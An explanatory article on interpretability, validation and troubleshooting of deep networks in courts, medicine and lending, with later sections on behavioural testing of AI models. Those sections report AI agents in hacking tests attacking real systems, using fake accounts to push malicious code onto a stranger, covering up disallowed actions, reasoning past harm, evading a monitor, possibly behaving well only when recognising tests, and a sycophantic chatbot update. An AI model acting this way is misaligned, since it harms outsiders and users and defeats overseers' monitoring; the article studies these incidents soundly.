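# Interpretability, troubleshooting and validation of deep-learning systems in legal and other high-stakes uses

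## What do interpretability, troubleshooting and validation mean here?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its input to its output. This matters in practice when the output affects someone's liberty, health or money. Some American judges consult computed risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, police forces search photograph databases with face-recognition software, hospitals use models to flag tumours, and banks use them to grade loan applicants. Many of the newer systems are deep networks, and even the engineers who build them cannot fully explain how they produce a given output. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what follows from this. Some argue that nobody can repair such a system, or even establish that it works, without understanding it. Others would test the system on enough cases to measure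 its error rate, and judge from that whether it is fit for use.

### Deep networks

A model is a formula that takes the facts of a new case and produces a prediction. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024), a law review article by a lawyer and a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a 14% chance of rearrest within two years of release. In machine learning, a program derives the formula from past cases, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes it. The *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, stresses that this "learning" is statistical and that people still select the data and define the task.

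A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on to the next layer. In a common design it passes on zero whenever the sum is negative. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the whole calculation is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a fixed offset, which training sets in the same way.

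Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a case with a known answer, measures how far the network's output is from that answer (the "loss", L), and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new w is the old w minus η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the outputs fit the known answers well. No one chooses the individual weights or records what each one is for.

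Anyone who has the finished network can print out every weight and check every multiplication, but that does not tell them why it produced a particular output. A single unit shows part of the reason. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 and −2 and an offset of zero, and outputs zero whenever the weighted sum is negative. If the second input is 0, raising the first from 3 to 4 raises the output from 1.5 to 2. If the second input is 1, the same change has no effect, because the sum stays at or below zero. The weight of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning, since its effect depends on the other input. In a large network, that input is itself computed by earlier layers, and there may be billions of weights. Garrett and Rudin describe the structure as a function of a function of a function, which gives these models their predictive power and also makes them hard to follow.

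Large language models are the deep networks behind chatbots. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers are still trying to find out, but with narrower aims. In December 2025, Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar turn at Anthropic toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

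### Complexity and secrecy

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give two possible reasons: the formula is too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner keeps it secret. Legal writing often does not distinguish between these reasons, and many of its best-known cases are about secrecy and involve no deep network.

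COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, is the standard example. Rudin and colleagues class it as a black box because it is proprietary. It can take in more than 130 variables, but outsiders have never seen the formula and cannot say how complicated it is. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the state need not disclose such risk-assessment information to the defence at sentencing. Baker and Hobart caution that not all criminal risk assessments use machine learning, let alone deep networks.

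Garrett and Rudin describe two more cases, both involving DNA evidence. New York City's medical examiner used statistical software, with no deep network, to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code in 2016, concerns about the program's accuracy came to light and it went out of use. In the second case, simple arithmetical mistakes in the statistics for the national DNA databank survived for more than fifteen years because the FBI had not published the figures. Both problems were ones an outside expert could find by reading the code or the figures.

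A court order that ends secrecy about a deep network still cannot make the network readable, because even the people who already hold its weights cannot read them. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* therefore treats the decisions of deep neural networks as a difficulty that persists even with greater transparency.

### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

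These three words pass for synonyms in much of the literature, and Garrett and Rudin insist on separating them.

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow from input to output. Their example is a scorecard for new criminal activity that courts in New Mexico adopted for decisions about release before trial:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
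| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The maximum score is 13. A judge can add up the points by hand and see which lines produced them. A judge can also see that the crime behind the current arrest adds no points, though many judges would have expected it to weigh heavily. The card does not show how accurate it is, so somebody has to measure that separately. Rudin and colleagues make the general point that interpretability gives people what they need to decide whether to trust a model, but is not itself a reason to trust it.

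Garrett and Rudin use "explainable" to describe a black box that comes with a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model gives its output. For example, an image classifier labels a photograph as containing a person, and an explanation program then highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Garrett and Rudin object that the highlighting often just picks out the edges in the picture, and looks much the same whether the label was right or wrong. The explanation may not match what the model did, and a user can't easily tell whether it does.

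Transparency means disclosing the formula and, where necessary, the code and data. A developer who publishes every weight of a deep network has made it transparent but not interpretable. Conversely, a lender might show an applicant exactly how it reached one decision but withhold the full model. The applicant can then follow the reasoning, but no outsider can test how the model performs on other people.

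### Validation

Validation means measuring how often a system is right on cases not used in its training. Developers divide their past cases into a training set, which the program uses to derive the model, and a test set, which they hold back. The separation matters because a flexible model can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including their chance patterns, and still do badly on new ones.

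Suppose a test set contains 1,000 released defendants, of whom the police rearrested 200 within two years. The model flags 240 people as likely to be rearrested. Of these, 140 were rearrested, and the other 100 are false positives. The 60 rearrested people it did not flag are false negatives. The model therefore made 160 errors, an error rate of 16%, which is only four percentage points lower than if it had flagged nobody. It missed 30% of the people who were rearrested (60 of 200) and wrongly flagged 12.5% of those who were not (100 of 800). For a flagged defendant, the relevant figure is the share of flags that were wrong, about 42% (100 of 240).

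Baker and Hobart cite an FBI report that its face-recognition system was 86% accurate at finding the right person when the search could return a list of fifty possible matches. A search counted as a success if the right face appeared anywhere in that list, even though the other matches were wrong. The percentage does not measure how often the system returns a list of strangers when the person is not in the database.

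Two extensions of the basic test matter in high-stakes work. External validation repeats the test on cases from a different place, population or period. Evaluators can also, as Garrett and Rudin note, measure how well a judge or doctor decides with the model's help instead of scoring the model alone.

An evaluator can count a model's errors on a test set using only the inputs, the outputs and the true answers, without looking inside the model.

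### Troubleshooting

Troubleshooting has five steps: noticing an error, locating its source, finding its cause, repairing it, and confirming the repair. On the scorecard, for example, a 30-year-old defendant might score 6: three points for a pending charge, one for a felony conviction and two for missed court dates. The defence lawyer knows the client has never missed a hearing, so she notices that the total is too high. She reads down the card and locates the source in the line for missed dates. A call to the clerk's office reveals the cause: the files of two men with the same name were merged. The clerk repairs the error by separating the files, and the recalculated score is 4. To confirm the repair properly, someone should also check the database for other namesakes.

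If the same faulty record went into a deep network, the lawyer might still find the score odd but would have no line to read. The lawyer could guess that the record was wrong, correct it and run the network again, and a lower score would support the guess. This requires the lawyer to suspect the record already and to have access to the system. It also works better for faulty inputs than for a fault in the weights, which has no single entry to correct.

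Faulty inputs are common. Garrett and Rudin cite Virginia's sentencing commission, which found that 45% of the cases it examined lacked the defendant's gender and 49% of drug cases lacked the type of drug. Rudin and colleagues mention people who may have spent extra years in prison because of typing errors in the inputs to a black box. A defendant who sees the inputs can catch a typing error even if nobody understands the formula. Errors of behaviour in large models are a different problem. Lindsey reports a growing need for root-cause analysis after Claude, Anthropic's model, and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

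### Three claims about understanding

The demand that high-stakes models be interpretable combines three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. Each claim has a strong form, that the task is impossible without understanding the model, and a weak form, that the task is only harder without it.

The first claim, about troubleshooting, has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that nobody can find and repair a model's errors without following its calculation, which a single well-documented repair of a black box would refute. The weak form is that the work takes longer, costs more or leaves more errors in place, so testing it requires comparisons. Rudin and colleagues, among the firmest advocates of interpretable models, claim only the weak form when they ask how a team could improve its data and methods without knowing how the model works: "It may be possible, but might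 be much more difficult." This concedes little in practice, because if tracing one defendant's score takes an expert three weeks, a public defender will not get it done.

Garrett and Rudin make a stronger claim about validation, that one cannot even assess whether AI brings real benefits without first having interpretability. Elsewhere in the same article they say only that black boxes are harder to validate, and they define evaluation as checking predictions against a separate test set, which works on a black box too. The stronger claim is therefore plausible only if it concerns more than measuring errors. It might mean, for instance, that without understanding a system nobody can know whether its measured error rate will hold for the next case, in another courthouse, or once people start acting on its predictions.

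The third claim is that a defendant, patient or loan applicant must be able to understand a result in order to contest it. Whether a black box makes contesting a result impossible or only harder depends on the ground of the challenge. Someone who says that the system had the wrong facts needs to see the inputs. Someone who says that it is too often wrong about people like them needs validation results broken down by group. Only someone who objects that the model weighed correct facts badly needs to see how it weighed them, and a black box may well make that challenge impossible. It is a separate question whether the law entitles anyone to see this or accepts proof of a low error rate instead.

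None of the claims applies to every use of a model. Rudin and colleagues exempt low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check and correct the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

Developers had doubts about relying on test scores well before the current generation of models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. Many said that aggregate statistics, meaning summary figures for the whole test set, could not be trusted as the sole way to validate a model. A physician who worked on a model for predicting deaths wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient, which a good average can easily hide. Others described how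 much work it took to trace faults after release. One lead data scientist found it gruelling to work out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused a problem, and then to find the right people to fix it.

The sample leans toward people who care about interpretability, since Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals and invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain their models' results to others. To address their distrust of models, the interviewees examined which factors drove a model's predictions. They also worked with specialists in the field to assemble cases on which the model should behave in a known way, and looked for unusual cases on which it might not. This closer testing works on a black box. A few interviewees thought that people expected too much of explanation. One head of machine learning said her team at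 least knew what data its model was trained on and what inputs it was using, whereas with a human decision-maker "you don't even know what they're using".

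## Why is an error in a deep network harder to trace than one in ordinary software?

When a hand-written program gives a wrong result, an investigator can compare what the code does with what its programmers intended. Investigators can't do this with a deep network, because nobody wrote down the rule that its weights apply.

### One wrong score in three systems

Suppose a pretrial office scores defendants before their first hearing, and one man's score is too low. He once spent 90 days in jail, and the score does not reflect it.

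If a conventional program produced the score, the fault might be a coding bug. Suppose the office's policy is to count jail sentences of 90 days or more, but the programmer typed "more than 90". An investigator can run the man's case one line at a time, see that the value for "prior jail sentence" stays at zero, and compare that line with the policy. Fixing the bug means changing one symbol. The office can then rerun its old cases, and only the scores of people with a sentence of exactly 90 days should change.

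A real case of this kind occurred in San Francisco in July 2017 and involved a nine-question scorecard. ABC7 News reported that the form had "no" for question 9, which asked whether the defendant had served a prior sentence. It should have had "yes", since he had served three months. The judge released him, and prosecutors later charged him over a robbery and murder five days after his release. In KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the nonprofit that ran the assessments said her staff seemed to have miscounted his days in jail. She promised to retrain them in reading criminal records.

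One answer on one form explained the score, but people discovered this only when they looked for the cause. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the score before the release, and the judge should also have had the criminal record. It is still hard to confirm that the forms are accurate. Sheriff's staff recently checked 22 assessments and rated them 98% accurate. The Superior Court of California (2026) pointed out that the sample was 0.27% of the 8,134 assessments done in 2025, which leaves a margin of error of at least 20%.

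If a deep network had produced the low score, the investigator could still compare the input with the court file. But if the input were correct, the investigator would have only unlabelled weights and intermediate values left to examine.

| Step | Program with a coding bug | Scorecard | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The output breaks a written policy | The total does not fit the file | The score looks odd, but no rule fixes what it should be |
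| Locate the source | Step through the code to one line | Read down the card to one answer | Check the inputs; the weights have no labels |
| Find the cause | Compare the line with the policy | Compare the answer with the court record | Guess at causes and test each guess |
| Repair it | Rewrite the line | Correct the answer | Correct the input, or change the data and retrain |
| Confirm the repair | Rerun the case and whatever uses that line | Add up the points again | Rerun a wide range of cases, since retraining may have changed any output |

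### Why there is no line to read

A network's developer never specifies how much a jail sentence should count, which makes an error hard to notice. If a network estimates a man's chance of rearrest at 14% and the police rearrest him, the prediction may still have been sound, because we would expect about one in seven people with that estimate to be rearrested.

A network with two units is enough to show the other difficulties. Its two inputs are j (a prior jail sentence) and c (a pending charge), each 1 for yes and 0 for no.

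unit A = max(0, 2j + c)

unit B = max(0, j + 3c − 2)

score = A + B

Someone with neither a jail sentence nor a pending charge scores 0. Either one alone gives 2, and the two together give 5. A scorecard would list the points for a jail sentence on one line. In this network, a jail sentence adds 2 points for a person with no pending charge and 3 for a person with one. Neither weight on j, the jail-sentence input, is 3, and the information about jail sentences is spread over both units.

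Unit A also responds to both jail sentences and pending charges, so an investigator can't label it "jail sentence", and switching it off would lower the score even of someone who has only a pending charge. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. The parts also interact. For example, the weight on j in unit B has no effect unless there is a pending charge.

Anyone can work all this out on paper for two units. In a large network, one fact may affect thousands of units. Each of those units also responds to many other facts and feeds into later layers, whose weights training has adjusted to the unit's present behaviour. Badly written software can be tangled too, but its programmers usually named the variables, and they can rewrite the code in separate pieces.

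### One symptom, several causes

Even an investigator who is sure that the score is wrong does not yet know what kind of fault to look for. At least five could produce the same low score:

- **Bad input.** A clerk left the jail sentence out of the record.
- **Mislabelled training data.** The training file lists people as "not rearrested" when police in another county had in fact rearrested them, so people with similar records look safer than they are.
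- **A shortcut.** In the county that supplied the data, most people with short jail sentences went on to a supervision programme that kept them out of trouble. The network therefore treats a short sentence as a sign of low risk, which fails wherever there is no such programme.
- **A missing subgroup.** The training data held almost no one of this man's age with a jail sentence, so the output for him is little better than a guess.
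- **A wrong threshold.** The network put his risk at 38%, which was about right, but the office flags people only from 40%.

Different faults need different repairs, and collecting more data would not fix a badly placed threshold. In Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), Cynthia Rudin says of black boxes in general that it is hard to tell whether a prediction is valid for an individual, because the fault may lie in that person's data or in the data behind the model.

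A readable model can narrow the search for an error. Rudin worked with the New York power company Con Edison on predicting which manholes would catch fire or explode, using records that went back to the 1890s. She recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* that the company's staff saw that the model relied on the number of neutral cables and objected that it shouldn't. The cause turned out to be a flaw in the database. The staff hadn't known about the flaw, but they noticed its effect because the model named the factor and they knew enough about cables to see that it made no sense. In a deep network, the same flaw would have affected the predictions without appearing as a named term, although experiments on the inputs might have exposed it.

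### A wrong answer on question 19

In July 2016, the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had spent 26 years in prison for his part in a fatal robbery when he was sixteen. One of its main reasons was his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment with a secret formula, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

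Rodríguez found the fault by comparing his assessment with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez. Another prisoner also had a "yes". His reassessment changed only that answer, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

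Rodríguez now knew the source and cause of the error, but it was never corrected. A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but no one did a new assessment, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the old score. The board granted him parole anyway. Wexler argues in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) that, without knowing the weights, he could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. Her longer account doesn't fully support this, since he did persuade the official. Secrecy delayed him and made him depend on fellow prisoners who were willing to show him their files.

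The COMPAS case provides little evidence about deep networks. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, write that COMPAS is not a machine-learning method of the kind now under debate. Its vendor has described it as logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. A person could probably follow that calculation if the company published it.

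Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from telling whether there was an error. In data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin, Wang and Coker found a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, whose COMPAS score for violence was 1, the lowest possible. They could not determine whether someone had mistyped the record, the program had miscalculated, or the formula gives such a person a 1.

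They also argue that long questionnaires invite mistakes. COMPAS collects up to 137 items. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75

or about 75%. The article puts it more strongly and says that a 1% error rate could cause multiple wrong entries on almost every form. On the same assumptions, only about 40% of forms would have two or more.

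Many of these mistakes would not affect a given score. In a reply to their critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the items, which lowers the figure to 23%. The vendor, equivant, claims in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs, which would lower it to about 6%. But equivant may be counting scales that each combine many answers, in which case a mistake in any of those answers would still matter. For a nine-question form like San Francisco's, the figure is about 9%. A deep network that takes in a whole medical record has far more entries that could be wrong, and its users cannot easily tell which of them affected the result.

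### Why a repair can break something else

A developer can correct a wrong input without changing the model, but fixing a fault in the weights requires more training. Suppose new data show that people with a jail sentence and no pending charge should score 3 on the two-unit network, not the 2 they score now. The network has no line of code where the developer could add a point, so the developer trains it on such a case. With a loss of ½(3 − score)² and a step size η of 0.15, one training step changes three numbers. The weight on j in unit A rises from 2 to 2.15, unit A's offset from 0 to 0.15, and the weight on unit A in the final sum from 1 to 1.3.

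| Defendant | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Jail sentence only | 2 | 3.0 |
| Pending charge only | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 6.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 |

The training step corrected the intended score but also raised the other three, which were already correct. In practice, developers include other kinds of cases in training, which pull those scores back toward their earlier values. This protects only the kinds of cases the developers thought to include.

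An update can improve a model's average performance and still introduce many new errors. Researchers call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in successive versions of small open language models. In the five main comparisons, the newer version was better on average by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, of which the older versions had solved between 43 and 125, each newer version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. These counts don't predict what a small fix would do to a hospital's model, because a new version involves much more than a targeted repair.

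A small fix may even be riskier than a large one. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The rate exceeded 60% in some cases, although on tasks such as summarising dialogue the measure is sensitive to very small changes in quality.

A developer also cannot find all of these errors by rechecking only the borderline cases. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that even an image classifier's confident, correct predictions can flip to wrong ones when the model is updated. Sheng and Lu tested whether the new model's confidence could identify the flips. On a multiple-choice test it did fairly well, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, when they looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly. In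 real use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that knowledge the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two ways developers can limit the damage: training the new model under a cap on negative flips, and keeping the old model in service and choosing between the two models' answers case by case. Keeping the old model also brings back old mistakes. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

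A programmer who repairs ordinary software can read the changed lines and look up which other parts of the program use them. Programmers also keep suites of old tests, because repairs can still break things. Retraining a deep network may change every weight slightly, so its developer has to rely on tests alone.

### Faults outside the network

Many failures can be diagnosed and fixed without understanding the model, because the model was not at fault. In San Francisco the decisive evidence was a criminal record, and in Rodríguez's case a ticked box. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) therefore go too far in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* when they ask how anyone could diagnose a problem in a machine-learning system without understanding the model, and call such understanding critical for fixing it.

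*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised in the United States, 43 of which were recalled. Of the recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software problems, and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. A device can fall into more than one of these groups, and a report does not prove what caused the recall. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone, which suggests that much of the trouble had little to do with a network's weights. In Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, one of the researchers who analysed 266 safety reports on such devices similarly says that problems with how people used them, and what for, were more likely than other problems to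 harm patients.

These figures probably understate errors inside the networks. People can report only the problems they notice, and a doctor who trusts the software when it wrongly clears a scan may never learn of the mistake. A broken cable or a confusing screen is much easier to notice.

To trace faults outside the network, the investigator mostly needs good records: the exact input, the model version, the raw output, the threshold in force, what the user saw and what the user did. If the logged input differs from the court file, the fault lies in data entry or in the transfer between databases. If the logged output was high but the screen displayed "low risk", the fault is probably in the interface. If the screen displayed "high risk" and the judge released the defendant anyway, the investigator should talk to the judge. If these checks find nothing wrong, the investigator is left with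 the weights and the training data, which can't be understood from the log.

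## How far can errors be found and fixed by testing behaviour alone?

An investigator who has ruled out bad records and a faulty interface can still experiment on the network without interpreting its weights. They can feed it altered cases, or retrain it on altered data, and compare the outputs.

### Experiments on a black box

Investigators usually start by grouping the errors. In the earlier test-set example, the model missed 60 of the 200 people whom police rearrested. Suppose 50 of the 200 had served a short jail sentence, and the model missed 30 of these (60%) but only 30 of the other 150 (20%). Short sentences may be causing the errors, but the investigator knows only that the two tend to occur together. If most of the 50 came from one county, the fault could equally lie in that county's records.

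Grouping works only on errors that somebody has found. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

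To find out whether an input affected an output, an investigator changes only that input. If a man's score rises when "short jail sentence" changes from yes to no, the "yes" was lowering his score. Researchers use the same method on chatbots. According to its summary of work reported in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the phrasing of users' inputs affects how much a model flatters them. In the parole case described earlier, Glenn Rodríguez learned how much question 19 could matter from another man's reassessment, which was an accidental experiment of this kind.

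That result strictly applied only to the other man's file, because the effect of one entry can depend on the rest. In the earlier two-unit network, a jail sentence or a pending charge alone gives a score of 2, but the two together give 5. Suppose the office detains anyone who scores 5. An investigator who adds either entry to a clean record will find it harmless, because the person is still not detained. But if a man has both entries, removing either one gets him released, which makes that entry look like the whole cause. The investigator has to try all four combinations to see that detention requires both entries. With 20 yes-or-no entries there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, so in practice people try the ones they already suspect.

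AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, sometimes make an error after a long series of steps. An investigator can replay the incident by restoring the situation just before the error, changing one piece of information or one instruction, and letting the model continue. Because the output varies from run to run, the investigator has to replay both the original and the altered version many times. A clear difference in how often the error occurs shows that the change would have made it more or less likely. It does not show why training produced a model that behaves this way.

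To find out whether the training data contributed to a fault, the investigator has to change the data and retrain the network. For the pretrial network, she might remove the suspect county's records, or add records from counties that have no supervision programme, then test the old and new versions on the same held-back cases. Training starts from random weights, so she needs several copies of each version to be sure that the data made the difference. If the copies trained on the changed data miss fewer people, the data contributed to the fault. If they don't, the suspect records may still be misleading, because another county's files could contain the same pattern and be enough to cause the same error. Retraining the largest models from scratch is very expensive, so their developers usually train an existing model further instead.

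### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

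Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on standard sets of questions, run safety checks, and had its own experts and a small number of users try it. The model generally did well on the questions, and the users liked it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

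The user trial was a poor way to catch this fault. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that flattered more could get better ratings. A larger trial with the same ratings would have measured the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI noticed the problem after two days of watching how people used the update. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. None of this required understanding the model's weights. But OpenAI had an easy option because it had kept an earlier version without the fault. Restoring that version also meant losing whatever the update had improved.

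Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, quoted in a post on its community forum). By 2 May it had a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also suspected that memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

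OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. This fits the idea that the changes did harm only in combination, like the two entries in the small network. But the tests did not measure sycophancy, so they could also have missed a single change that caused the whole problem. OpenAI could find out by training a version with every combination of the suspected changes, which would take eight versions for the three it named, and measuring sycophancy in each. The company described no such experiment and called its explanation an early assessment. It did add sycophancy tests to its release process, which should help it notice this fault next time, whatever the cause was.

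### An attack during a government test

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that come with public versions. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

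AISI's security staff discovered the incident when they noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The exercise itself was partly at fault, because some of the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. This might explain why a model looked for another route, but not why it targeted a stranger.

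One clue was that Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The investigators took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "sim", and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

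They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 per model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it continued the task instead of answering questions, it went on to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the investigators added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still prepared or carried out the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

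So a lack of information does not explain the attack, at least at that late stage, whereas an explicit ban had a large effect. The replays began when the model was about to submit the code, so AISI could not tell from them how the same facts would have affected the model at the outset. Timing may matter, since XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that the models almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

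Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them well.

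The investigators also suggest that the model's safety training may have worked for direct questions but carried over badly to long, difficult tasks. Both explanations fit the replays, and both could be true. AISI could not test them properly because it lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training, and it describes its evidence about training as relatively indirect.

The gap between models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often answered yes but attacked anyway. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap.

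Much of this evidence comes from the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a task. The investigators say they could not have understood the incident without it, but they had no way to check that it reflected what drove the behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Bad reasoning can also hide an error from automated checks. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

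AISI put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the problem went beyond one incident. Anthropic made the Mythos and Opus models in the table, and OpenAI made the GPT models. The third column gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason for not doing so that appeared in the model's chain of thought in other runs.

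| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
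| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. Counting only attempts would have made them look equally safe, even though a model that held back because an attack looked difficult might go ahead with an easy one.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they more often recognised that they were being tested. Repeating the same exercises would not show how much each explanation accounts for the improvement, because the newer models could recognise those as tests too.

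### Passing the test that revealed the fault

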